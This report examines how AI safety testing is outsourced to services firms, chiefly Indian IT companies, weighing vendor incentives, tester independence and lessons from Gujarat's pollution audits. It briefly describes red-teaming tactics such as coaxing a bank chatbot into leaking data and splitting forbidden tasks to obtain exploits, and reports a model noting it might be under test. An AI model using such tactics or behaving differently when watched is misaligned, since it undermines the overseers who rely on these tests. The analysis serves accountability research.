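# Outsourcing AI safety testing to services firms: effects on rigor and accountability

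## AI safety testing and the firms hired to do it

AI safety testing looks for harmful or unsafe behavior in an AI system, usually before customers or employees rely on it. Some organizations do this testing themselves, and others pay an outside firm. These firms now include IT services companies, which build, run and test software for other businesses. Several of the largest are Indian. Infosys and HCLTech both advertise AI testing, and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) builds software for controlling AI systems.

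The client is the organization that pays for the testing, the vendor is the firm that does it, and the statement of work is the contract document that lists the tasks, limits, price and deliverables of one job. The client is buying findings, which are recorded failures of the tested system together with the evidence for them, such as what a tester typed and the answer the system should not have given. But the client also wants to launch the system, and the vendor would like to be hired again, so the vendor has some reason to keep the findings few or mild. The main questions that outsourcing raises are how often this happens and who is accountable for it if someone is later harmed.

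### Red teaming, evaluations and guardrails

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about accounts.

Red teaming means trying to make the chatbot fail, as an adversary would. A tester might pose as a son whose mother has just died and coax the chatbot over a dozen messages into revealing her balance. If one story fails, the tester tries another. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to military planning and says cybersecurity adopted it from there long before AI companies did.

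An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks or prompts (the text a user sends to the model) with a rule for scoring the results. For the bank, a tester could write 500 questions about loans, each in two versions that differ only in the customer's name, and count how often the advice changes. Anyone can run the same 500 pairs next month and compare the scores. But an evaluation covers only what its designers thought of beforehand. Red teaming can find problems nobody thought of, but its totals are hard to interpret because they depend on the testers' time and skill. Forty failures may mean that the chatbot is bad or that the team is good, and a report of no failures may mean that the team made little effort. Zhang and colleagues point out that the field has no standard way to measure whether a red-teaming exercise succeeded.

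A guardrail is a filter, rule or monitor around a model that blocks unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. The bank could install a filter that stops any answer containing an account number. A guardrail is strictly a repair rather than a test, but vendors sell the two together, and guardrails need testing too. At an investor event in February 2026, Infosys's head of global services, Balakrishna D.R., said that Denmark's Danske Bank had wanted ChatGPT with guardrails, according to the transcript that Infosys (2026) filed with the stock exchanges. Infosys built the bank an internal version, which had more than 16,000 users.

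### Kinds of tester, kinds of client

Four sorts of outside organization do this work, and they differ in what they know and in how they live.

An IT services firm often already runs the client's software, which gives it a head start on testing. Salil Parekh, the chief executive of Infosys, told the same investors that his company probably understands some clients' systems about as well as the clients' own teams do. This existing work also means that the test may be a small part of a much larger account, which the firm will not want to risk over an unfavorable report.

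A business process outsourcing (BPO) firm supplies large teams for routine work such as content moderation, which means reviewing social media posts for material that breaks the rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, BPO staff who do red teaming earn an hourly or per-task rate and typically follow structured guidelines. One company can provide both BPO and IT services. Infosys, for example, is an IT services firm with a BPO arm, Infosys BPM, and both can work on the same job.

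Security specialists are usually small firms whose only business is breaking into systems, and they sell the skill of a few people. An independent evaluator is a nonprofit, university group or government institute that tests models and does not depend on selling services to the client for its income. The UK AI Security Institute is an example.

The firm named on a contract does not determine who does the testing. Zhang and colleagues sort red teamers by how they are paid, what expertise they need and how they relate to the organizer. This gives four groups: hired experts such as doctors and security analysts, contractors at BPO firms, gig workers on platforms such as Prolific, and unpaid volunteers. A client that hires a well-known services firm could get a specialist or a group of people following a script, and the price and brochure might be much the same in both cases.

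The client is either a lab, which builds models, or a deploying company, which puts a model built by someone else into a product or an office. A lab can retrain the model, and its testers have to consider what anyone in the world might do with it. A deploying company usually cannot change the model itself, but it can rewrite the instructions, cut off access to some records, add a guardrail or switch suppliers. Its testers have the narrower job of checking whether the assistant, when connected to the company's records, misbehaves toward its customers.

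Labs hire outside testers, and Zhang and colleagues count BPO contractors among the people large technology companies have brought in for red teaming. But the services that IT services firms advertise are aimed mostly at companies that deploy AI. *Indian IT firms emerge as key partners for global AI labs* (IANS, 2026), which draws on a brokerage report, describes partnerships in which the Indian firms install the labs' products at other businesses. So the typical client for the Indian firms' testing services is a bank, insurer or manufacturer that has bought an AI system and wants someone to check it.

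### What the Indian firms sell

Nearly all public information about these services comes from the firms that sell them. A vendor's page is good evidence of what a client can buy and how the vendor wants the client to think about it, but not of how well the service works.

The plainest offer is HCLTech's *AI Red Teaming*, which the company addresses to enterprises and says can deliver results in as little as four weeks. The work has four phases:

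1. The vendor and client define the scope and the model under test, and the vendor produces a sample report.
2. The vendor writes a test plan that names the tools, tactics and measures.
3. Its staff attack the system and describe the weaknesses they find.
4. The client receives a final report with prioritized recommendations, and a completion certificate.

HCLTech says that traditional red teaming examines a system's security, while AI red teaming examines a model's behavior and resistance to misuse. The targets it lists include data leaks, biased or toxic answers, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

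The sample report in the first phase is supposed to show early findings and "opportunities for further engagement", so the first thing the client reads is partly a sales document. That is normal in consulting, but it gives the vendor a reason to find problems. HCLTech names no standard that a system must meet to earn the completion certificate, so the certificate shows only that a test took place. A customer or regulator could easily mistake it for a pass. HCLTech also describes jobs for a pharmaceutical company and a transportation company, but these cannot serve as case evidence because a disclaimer says they are illustrative and rest on "representative client scenarios".

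Infosys BPM's *Hacking Away at AI, Ethically* (2026) describes a job for an unnamed global maker of electronic devices that wanted to test the AI system its employees used. The manufacturer chose Infosys through a competitive tender. Infosys's Responsible AI Office provided the governance expertise, and Infosys BPM provided the people to carry out the test attacks.

The team started by assessing how the system was built and where it was exposed. It then assembled 60,000 prompts across nine risk areas, combined them with more than 40 attack techniques, and ran them through an automated pipeline that sent the attacks and judged the responses. Next, the team red teamed the system manually with more than 16 kinds of attack. It also tested image guardrails with safe and unsafe pictures. Infosys BPM reports that more than 4,200 vulnerabilities were identified and mitigated, about 70 per thousand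 prompts, along with a further 210 from 320 manual attempts.

As reported, about 7 percent of the automated attacks and about 66 percent of the manual ones exposed a weakness. The two totals may count different things, so these rates do not show that people are nine times better at this than scripts. The rate per thousand prompts suggests that the automated total counts successful prompts, so a single weakness might account for hundreds of them, whereas the manual total supposedly counts distinct problems. Even that is uncertain, because the narrative calls the 210 manual findings "unique vulnerabilities" and the summary of benefits calls them "high risk issues", which is a different claim. Infosys BPM gives no breakdown by severity and cites no outside party in the story to confirm that the 4,200 were real or that the repairs held.

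The same vendor found the problems, fixed them and reported that they were fixed. This is convenient for a client in a hurry, and the people who found a flaw may well be the best ones to fix it, but it means the vendor is judging its own work. In a brochure, a vendor also wants to report a large number of problems and say that all of them were mitigated. The worry that vendors will play down problems applies instead to their private reports to clients, which outsiders almost never see.

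Much of the newer business is in guardrails for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. Dhruvaraj (2026) surveyed this market in October in *Indian IT firms develop AI agent controls as security concerns rise*. TCS had won a contract with a global insurer to build an AI platform and a "control tower" to oversee the insurer's own agents and those from other suppliers. Kalyan Kumar, president of HCLSoftware, argued that companies would need both AI-based monitoring and systems that follow fixed rules. Tech Mahindra, another Indian firm, had set up a responsible AI practice. As Dhruvaraj describes them, these projects all concern control, and none includes an adversarial test of whether the controls hold.

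The article also reports a survey by Cognizant, a competing services firm, in which 83 percent of respondents had had an AI-related security incident in the previous 24 months. Among organizations rated best in class on a single measure, such as guardrails, the share was still 67 to 78 percent. Cognizant, which sells security services, concludes that clients should connect all of these measures. The figures could also mean that single controls do not help much. They don't reliably support either conclusion, because companies that use the most AI probably have both more guardrails and more incidents.

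In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an account that Outlook Business retold, that India was testing sensitive banking and government software for weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model might expose. Infosys and TCS were running tests in a secure environment, and Infosys was also patching Finacle, its widely used banking software. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, was separately examining the Aadhaar identity program and government login systems. Access to Mythos was restricted at the time, so the testers reportedly used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used AI as an attacker's tool against conventional software. They show that Indian authorities trust the two firms with adversarial work on critical systems, but they are little evidence of whether the firms can judge the behavior of an AI model.

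### The size of the market

The technology services industry behind these offers contributes nearly 7 percent of India's GDP, according to *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), a report from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute. Rest of World puts the IT industry at $300 billion and says its leading firms are pursuing the "deployment layer", the work of making AI function inside other companies. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reported that clients are demanding steep price cuts at the same time.

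Revenue from AI of all kinds is growing fast. AI made up 5.5 percent of Infosys' revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Gandharv (2026), in *Infosys Q2 Earnings*, reported from the company's earnings call that the share reached 10.5 percent in the quarter ending September 2026, up from 8.2 percent in the previous quarter. Infosys' total revenue in the September quarter was $5,145 million, according to its *Differentiated AI strategy and a sharp focus on value unlock* (2026), so AI brought in about $540 million. TCS reported annualized AI revenue of $3.1 billion. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) warns against comparing such figures because the firms define them differently.

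None of these firms appears to publish revenue, headcount or a number of contracts for AI safety testing. The nearest category is "AI trust" at Infosys, which covers cybersecurity as well as responsible AI. It is one of six areas in the company's AI business, which together contain 30 offerings and about 100 sub-offerings. When Dinesh Rao, a chief delivery officer, presented the six areas to investors, he gave client examples for several but none for trust, though he did say that "we want to monetize the trust for our customers". Nobody outside Infosys can tell, even roughly, what share of the $540 million comes from testing.

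That gap limits what anyone can say about the practice. Indian firms certainly offer outsourced AI safety testing, and at least one vendor has described a job in some detail. But it is unclear from the public record whether this is an established line of work or a few projects and a set of web pages.

### Softening, narrow scoping and loss

A test can fail the people who rely on it in several ways, which need different remedies. In the earlier bank example, a tester might get the chatbot to reveal a stranger's balance in 30 of 100 attempts.

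Softening means reporting a finding as less severe, less frequent or less certain than the evidence shows. The report to the bank might read "occasional disclosure under unusual conditions, medium priority". Each word is defensible, but the reader still gets the wrong idea. Softening can happen without anyone lying or even deciding to do it, as when a junior tester writes "serious" and a manager who knows the client changes it to "moderate", both believing they are being fair.

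A narrowly scoped test can produce an accurate report but cover too little of the system. Suppose the statement of work covers only the English chat window, but the chatbot also answers in Hindi and reads documents that customers upload. The testers never try Hindi or uploaded documents, so they have no findings there to soften. An honest and skillful vendor can therefore miss the worst problem in the system, and the fault may lie entirely with the client, who limited the scope to save money or meet a launch date.

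Loss occurs when someone notices a failure but the knowledge never reaches anyone who could act on it. The 30 balances may be recorded in row 212 of a spreadsheet while the client's executives read only a ten-slide summary. The bank's security team may receive the finding and never pass it to the team that runs the chatbot. Or the tester may notice a problem outside the assigned task, decide it is not his business, and write nothing down. That last case is an example of vendor silence, in which a vendor's staff do not tell the client about problems they know of.

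Each failure shows up in different evidence. To catch softening, a reviewer compares the report with the raw test logs. The logs don't reveal narrow scoping, so the reviewer has to compare the statement of work with how people actually use the system. Lost findings can be detected only by tracing individual findings from the testers' notes to the client's list of repairs. One failure can also make another more likely, since a finding that somebody has softened to "medium" is much easier to lose.

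### Which evidence bears on these contracts

No one seems to have done the ideal study, which would independently repeat each test from a hundred of these contracts and compare the results. The available evidence varies in how directly it bears on the question.

The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who do the work. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or near red teaming in China, two of whom worked for outside firms that test other companies' generative AI. Two people are a very small sample. Their employers also look more like security specialists than like Infosys or HCLTech, and Chinese rules on content shape what testers there look for. Interviews like these can show that a pressure exists and how it works in practice, but not how common it is.

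Outsourced content moderation and offshore software testing offer far more evidence, though about slightly different work. Moderation is comparable to red teaming because both expose workers to disturbing material and draw on BPO staff. Zhang and colleagues argue that red teaming may repeat moderation's history, in which a push for volume and speed led to high turnover and lawsuits. They base this analogy on earlier research on content workers, not on measurements of red teamers. The analogy is weakest for the tasks themselves. A moderator compares an existing post with a written policy, while a red teamer has to invent the attack, and a bored or frightened red teamer can do a bad job without anyone noticing.

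Offshore software testing is commercially similar to outsourced AI safety testing. Often the vendors are the same, the contracts take a similar form, and the tester has to bring bad news to a customer in another country. The two differ in what is being tested. Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, told investors that older technology was deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output, whereas an AI model will probably answer the same prompt differently each time. A conventional bug usually plainly violates a specification, and a developer can often reproduce it. A chatbot's bad answer may not come back on the second try, and people can disagree about whether it was bad, which makes it easier to play down a finding. If studies of software testing find that testers hold back bad news even about ordinary bugs, the problem is likely to be at least as large in AI testing.

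Auditing in other industries is the source of evidence least like AI safety testing, but it has the best measurements. Researchers have sometimes compared an auditor's report with an independent check of the same factory or accounts, which let them measure directly how much the auditor softened the findings. The incentive to soften findings carries over well to AI testing, since in many of these industries the inspected company picks and pays the inspector. The size of the effect does not carry over, because no instrument can measure most of what a red team looks for the way a second inspector can remeasure a smokestack's emissions.

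## Deciding who should test: own staff, a services firm or an independent evaluator

A client can test its AI system with its own staff, hire a services firm, or invite an independent evaluator, and many combine these. Nobody seems to have compared all three on the same system, so the evidence is indirect. The most detailed evidence comes from system cards, in which labs describe how they tested a new model. Labs write these cards about their own testing, and the cards cover whole models rather than products such as a bank's chatbot. They are better evidence of what outside testers had to work with than of how well anyone tested.

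### How the options compare

Employees usually have the most access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's own red teamers could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the internal policies behind the safeguards. Four private red-teaming firms had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, a testing connection that showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. OpenAI's red teamers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, but the four firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

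Access probably explains part of that difference, but the internal team also used a lot of computing power, including an estimated 200,000 hours of AI chip time for one part of its automated search. OpenAI does not say whether its own team's jailbreaks would have met the criteria it applied to the firms, or whether the firms started work after the repairs. The result therefore doesn't show that the firms were worse testers.

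The gap in access is much smaller for a deploying company. A bank that rents a model can't see inside it either. It can give a vendor a copy of the chatbot loaded with fake accounts, and the vendor then sees nearly everything the bank's own staff can.

Employees understand the system but may know little about the harms. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four Microsoft employees rather than a new study, argues that company red teamers may have little training in the relevant languages, cultures or law, and that their employers' incentives do not reward such expertise. An independent evaluator tends to know one danger very well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, can judge answers about viruses but would be little help with answers about mortgages. A services firm may know the client's industry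 and software but employ nobody who could judge answers about viruses.

There are no public prices to compare. A company pays an internal team all year, whether or not it has a launch, and Gillespie and colleagues expect smaller companies to turn to specialist startups because they cannot afford their own team. A services firm can supply forty people for six weeks and then move them to another client. An independent evaluator may charge little or nothing but has limited time. A government institute that is busy with the most capable models has little reason to test an insurer's claims assistant.

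An employee who finds something alarming may be unable to say so publicly without breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and a vendor's staff usually work under confidentiality terms too. Independence from the product team depends more on who receives the report than on who employs the tester. For example, a bank's risk department can test a chatbot without permission from the people who built it, while a vendor hired by the product manager reports to the person who most wants to launch it.

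### The case for a services firm

Language coverage is probably the best reason to hire a services firm. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), according to its *System Card* (2026). The list omits Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali. A BPO firm that already answers customer calls in Bengali employs people who know the slang and the local scams, which an engineer with a translation tool may miss even when the translation is correct.

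AI has weakened part of the case for hiring a services firm. In Anthropic's longer test conversations, another Claude model plays the user, following instructions that the company's policy experts wrote. A model can also write ten thousand Bengali prompts overnight, so a large team of prompt writers is less useful than it was a few years ago. People still have to check whether the automated grader correctly identifies answers that would help a loan scammer in Dhaka, and a services firm can probably find twenty qualified people faster than the client can.

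Services firms also offer a disciplined, repeatable process. In their ordinary business, they work from a written plan, log every test and retest after each release. This helps a client that expects to change its AI supplier every year and wants to run the same tests on the new model. A talented internal red team may keep its best attacks in chat threads and lose them when somebody resigns. HCLTech's four phases are an example of what the firms promise, but there seems to be no public measurement of how closely any of them follow such a plan on AI work.

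Outside testers also don't start from the developers' list of risks. Developers who wrote the rule "never reveal an account number" will test the chatbot by asking for account numbers. They are less likely to ask which pharmacy a customer paid last week, which could reveal an illness, because if they had thought of that, they would have written a rule for it. Similarly, according to Gillespie and colleagues, social media platforms that first relied on their own employees to judge harmful content often underestimated the harm to women and to marginalized racial and ethnic groups.

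The same essay describes a 2023 exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON, where more than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models. They included novices and children, a wider range than most internal red teams have. This supports bringing in outsiders, but it supports hiring a vendor less strongly, because the volunteers could try anything they thought of, while BPO workers often follow a script.

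### The case against

A services firm loses the advantage of being an outsider if it also built the system. Infosys built Danske Bank's internal version of ChatGPT. If the bank asked Infosys to red team it, the testers would be checking their colleagues' work and might well share their assumptions. This problem will come up often because IT services firms increasingly sell development, guardrails and testing together.

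Thin domain knowledge is a more general problem, as Anthropic's tests for help with biological and chemical weapons show. The model gave dose figures that were guesses and made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. Testers who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch such errors, while those who didn't carried them into their plans. A generalist reading the same answers could easily have recorded a useless recipe as a dangerous one, or missed the one detail that mattered. Specialists also disagreed with each other. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Three raters are too few to establish who was right, but a score from someone with no knowledge of chemistry would have been of very little use.

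Ordinary businesses face a milder form of this problem. A tester who does not know the lending rules, for example, cannot tell that a polite, fluent answer about a loan is illegal.

Large teams can also be less impressive than they sound. Gillespie and colleagues report that Anthropic, early on, recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers, told them to "make the AI behave badly", and had the same workers judge whether the answers were harmful. This collects many failures cheaply but is a poor way to learn how serious they are. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that labor becomes harder to trace when a company splits work into small pieces across a scattered global workforce. A client may then have trouble finding out who tested what.

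Finally, a services firm depends on the client for its next contract. Employees depend on the client too, but the client can decline to renew a vendor's contract more easily than it can drop its whole risk department.

### Three meanings of "independent"

A tester can be called independent because the developer does not employ it, does not pay it, or does not control what it examines and publishes. Testers often meet some of these conditions but not others, so a firm can truthfully call itself independent while a reader assumes far more than it means.

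An in-house team is independent in none of these senses, although a company can give its risk department real control over what to test. A services firm is independent only in the first sense. The client pays it, and the contract normally sets what it tests and who may read the report. Most security specialists are in the same position, but some bring their own tests. Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, wrote its own tasks for Claude Fable 5.1, so Anthropic had less control over the scope than a client that gives a vendor a list of what to test.

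Nonprofit evaluators are harder to classify. They are not the developer's employees, and some take no fee from it. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that labs often reward outside experts with prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities instead of money. An evaluator that annoys a lab may also lose access to its next model.

Independent evaluators also vary in how much control they have over the scope of their work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with background from METR's own earlier work. It supplemented this with a small number of its own tests. METR also said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular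 threshold in its policies. The assessment was therefore in large part an independent review of the developer's own information, which is useful but much less than an independent test.

A government institute has the best claim to all three kinds of independence. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded and can publish what it finds, but it relies on the lab for access. This mattered with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute needed only six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute was unable to verify the fix in that final version. The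 fix may have worked, but the public had to rely on the word of OpenAI and the testers it had chosen, without confirmation from the tester that had no stake in the launch.

### What the labs' system cards disclose

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself. It brings in outside evaluators under the framework it uses to comply with laws in California and the EU. OpenAI also combines its own tests with outside ones. The table lists what the two labs report about the main outside testers of their September 2026 models.

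| Outside tester | Model | Time or amount of testing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra | "Limited" time for one set of tests; no figure | Raw reasoning; automatic summaries of it were often missing |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Three days | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for two of the days |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | No duration | Pre-release versions with and without safeguards |
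| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | No duration; 258 challenges in three sets | Little detail |
| Four unnamed red-teaming firms | GPT-6 Astra | No figure | Grey-box |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | Visible reasoning, plus internal information |
| Trajectory Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | Model with its safeguards on |
| 10a Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 prompts | Little detail |
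| Gray Swan | Both labs' models | 1,810 attacks on Astra; 24 coding scenarios and 200 queries on Fable | Little detail |

Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in AI systems, found that Astra rarely misbehaved. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI deserves credit for printing that conclusion, because the low rates alone would have reassured readers far too much.

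The result from the four unnamed firms is harder to use because OpenAI publishes neither the hours they worked nor the number of attempts they made. "No qualifying jailbreaks" could be the outcome of a thousand hours of skilled work or of a week of light testing. OpenAI says it has worked with these firms across several launches, which lets them learn its systems but also gives each firm a long-standing customer to keep.

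Anthropic's much more detailed account of Trajectory Labs' testing shows how a client can revise a tester's count. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks, meaning possible failures of the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then read the transcripts. In one case, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Six of these produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 alone had produced no working end-to-end exploit, and said it expected weaker models to do about as well without Fable.

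That may be right, but a real attacker would also split up the task and use a second model, so someone else could reasonably have counted the four as failures. Anthropic, the client, made the final decision and does not report whether Trajectory Labs agreed. Because the reasoning is public, readers can judge the decision for themselves, which they can't do from OpenAI's short account of its four firms.

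Neither lab's account of these jobs covers the price, the testers' right to publish independently, or what the testers asked for and did not get. None of the testers in the table is an Indian IT services firm. The closest to a large services firm in Anthropic's account is Deloitte, which helped develop two virology tests with SecureBio and Signature Science. Anthropic also uses "data work platforms" to recruit people for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but its section on these workers names no platform. If BPO staff test frontier models, they are probably among these workers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes red teaming in general as often opaque because of nondisclosure agreements.

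### Which tester for which system

For a bank's chatbot, the best choice is usually a services firm or security specialist that had no part in building it, working for the bank's risk department. The bank's own staff should list the harms to test for and decide how serious each finding is, since they know the lending rules and will have to explain any leak to customers. The outside firm supplies the attacks and the labor. An independent evaluator is unlikely to be available, and the bank loses little by doing without one because it can give the outside firm the access it needs.

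A BPO firm is most useful for testing a consumer assistant offered in many languages. If the company tests Anthropic's 16 policy areas with 50 prompts each in twenty languages, it will have 16,000 answers to score. Software can write most of the prompts and do the first scoring, but native speakers need to check a good sample and devise local attacks that nobody at headquarters would think of. The company's own staff should set one severity standard for all the languages, since otherwise the Korean team may rate a failure as minor when the Portuguese team would call it serious. It would be worth paying a second, unconnected group to repeat part of the work in the two or three languages with the most users.

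The lab's own experts and independent evaluators should both test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological weapon. A general services firm lacks the specialists for this, and the lab has good reason not to expose a large workforce to hazardous answers. Specialist contractors can still do narrow jobs, as Irregular and Trajectory Labs did. But the independent evaluators need more than three days and access to the model's reasoning, and at least one should be able to test the final version before its public release.

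## Choosing and paying the vendor

The client chooses the testing firm and agrees on its fee, which gives the tested party power over its tester. A manager whose launch is delayed by an unfavorable report will also help choose the vendor for the next job, so the vendor has a reason to soften its findings even if nobody asks it to.

No client or vendor seems to have published the payment terms of an AI safety testing contract. The best evidence on the conflict of interest when clients choose and pay their own testers comes from pollution auditing, where researchers stopped companies from choosing or paying their auditors and measured the effect. The evidence on fees comes from press reports about Indian IT firms' other work.

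### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, set up a system of environmental audits. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their air and water pollution on three visits and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. By 2009 the auditors, the plants and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, the regulator recertified them every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

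Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. Of 473 plants in two cities, they randomly chose 233 for a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a common pool. The fee in the first year was a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, then about $960. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the pollution readings, usually within days, to check them. Auditors knew this could happen but not when. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

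The researchers also backchecked some of the comparison plants to measure how inaccurate audits were when the plant paid the auditor. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the researchers' own network, says that 29 percent of reports in the comparison group falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit, when 59 percent did. They placed nearly three-quarters of the plants just under the limit, while the backchecks found only 19 percent there.

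Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, which cut the rate from 29 percent to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they were more truthful at the plants the researchers had assigned them than at the plants that had hired them. Lack of skill therefore can't explain the false reports, and stricter credentials would probably not have prevented them. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just under the particulate limit, while backchecks found only 14 percent there. But the plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones cut their emissions the most.

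The experiment does not show which change mattered most. Random assignment, the common pool, the backchecks and a higher fee all began at the same time, and the accuracy payments followed a year later. Auditors may have become more honest because the plants no longer chose them, because a college might soon remeasure the same chimney, or because the fee now covered the laboratory bill. Anyone who copies only one of these features cannot count on an 80 percent improvement.

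Gujarat adopted a version of the new system. According to J-PAL's case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (last updated September 2022), the regulator introduced software across the state in March 2015 that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. J-PAL says the state adopted the reforms tested in the experiment, but the case study describes only random assignment and fixed payment in any detail, and it gives no new measurement of the audits' accuracy.

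### What a low price can reveal

The regulator could have suspected from the fees alone that many audits were not thorough. Plants in the comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit cost between 20,000 and 40,000 rupees, with textile plants, which made up most of the study, at the top of that range. Auditors and plants also told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. That is too little to pay a laboratory to analyze a full set of samples, so many auditors probably never took some of the readings they reported.

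A client can do the same calculation for an AI test. For the consumer assistant in the previous section, with 16,000 answers in twenty languages, native speakers would need about 133 hours to check one answer in ten at five minutes each. That doesn't include time for anyone to try their own attacks. A quote that pays for only 60 hours of native speakers' time cannot cover the work, however good the vendor is.

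The cost of an audit is less certain for AI than it was for smokestacks. In Gujarat, the researchers estimated it from the regulator's list of charges for pollution sampling. AI testing has no such price list, and automation makes parts of it cheaper. A low quote therefore does not prove that a vendor will skip the work, but it is a good reason to ask how many hours people will spend on the job and which tasks software will do.

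### What AI testing shares with the Gujarat audits

The basic arrangement is the same, since the client chooses the vendor, negotiates the price and decides whether to hire it again. The client also can't easily tell from the report whether the testing was thorough or hasty. Duflo and colleagues point to another Indian system that works this way, where companies planning large projects hire consultants to predict the environmental damage. They call the consultants' reports "invariably clean", though they give no figures.

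AI testing differs from the Gujarat audits mainly in who reads the report. A plant in Gujarat bought its audit to satisfy a regulator that could close it down, so a falsely favorable report was worth money to the plant. AI test results often don't go to a regulator. A bank that privately tests its own chatbot gains nothing from a falsely favorable report, because it will have to deal with any leaks the test missed. Its vendor therefore has less incentive to please the client than the Gujarat auditors had.

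It is not always weak, though. A product manager at the bank may need a clean report to get the launch past the risk department, which puts the manager in the plant's position and the risk department in the regulator's. A company is also in the plant's position when it wants a report to show customers, or a completion certificate like those HCLTech issues. A client commissioning a test should therefore ask who needs the report to persuade someone else, and should not let that person choose the tester.

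Without a regulator, there is also nobody to assign vendors at random or pool the fees. A large company could do something similar internally. Its risk department could approve four or five vendors, pick one at random for each new product and pay it from a central budget, with the product team having no say in the choice or the payment. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for AI. It would at least stop the product manager from rewarding a lenient tester, although a vendor that wants other business from the company would still have reason to be lenient.

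### What each kind of fee rewards

Clients have traditionally paid IT firms for time and materials or a fixed price, but some newer contracts pay for results (Malik, 2026, *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*). A client could also pay a tester for each finding, as companies do when they reward outsiders for reporting security bugs. The discussion of testing below relies mostly on reasoning about incentives, since nobody seems to have compared these payment methods on AI tests.

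An hourly fee pays the vendor for time worked, regardless of what the testing finds. A tester who notices something odd on the last afternoon can spend another two days on it without costing the vendor money. But the vendor also earns more by working slowly or by filling the team with juniors. Timesheets help only a little, because they don't distinguish forty hours of half-hearted prompting from forty hours of inventive attacks.

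Under a fixed price, a vendor that finds an odd result on the last afternoon loses money by investigating it, since every extra hour comes out of its profit. The cheapest way to do the job is to run the standard prompts, write up what they catch and stop. But a fixed fee also pays the vendor the same amount whether the report is favorable or unfavorable, which is an advantage. The researchers in Gujarat also paid a fixed fee in the first year, but they set it high enough to cover the work and sent someone to check that work.

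Paying per finding should discourage the vendor from softening its results, since it earns money for each failure it reports, but it creates disputes about how to count failures. If a tester gets the bank's chatbot to reveal a stranger's balance in 30 of 100 attempts, the vendor will count 30 failures and the client will count one. The vendor also earns the most by finding many easy failures of the same type, and earns nothing for a week spent establishing that a dangerous part of the system is sound. The client, meanwhile, decides what counts and saves money by rejecting findings. Under such a fee, Anthropic's ruling on Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks would have cut the bill to zero, though there is no sign that Anthropic paid the firm this way.

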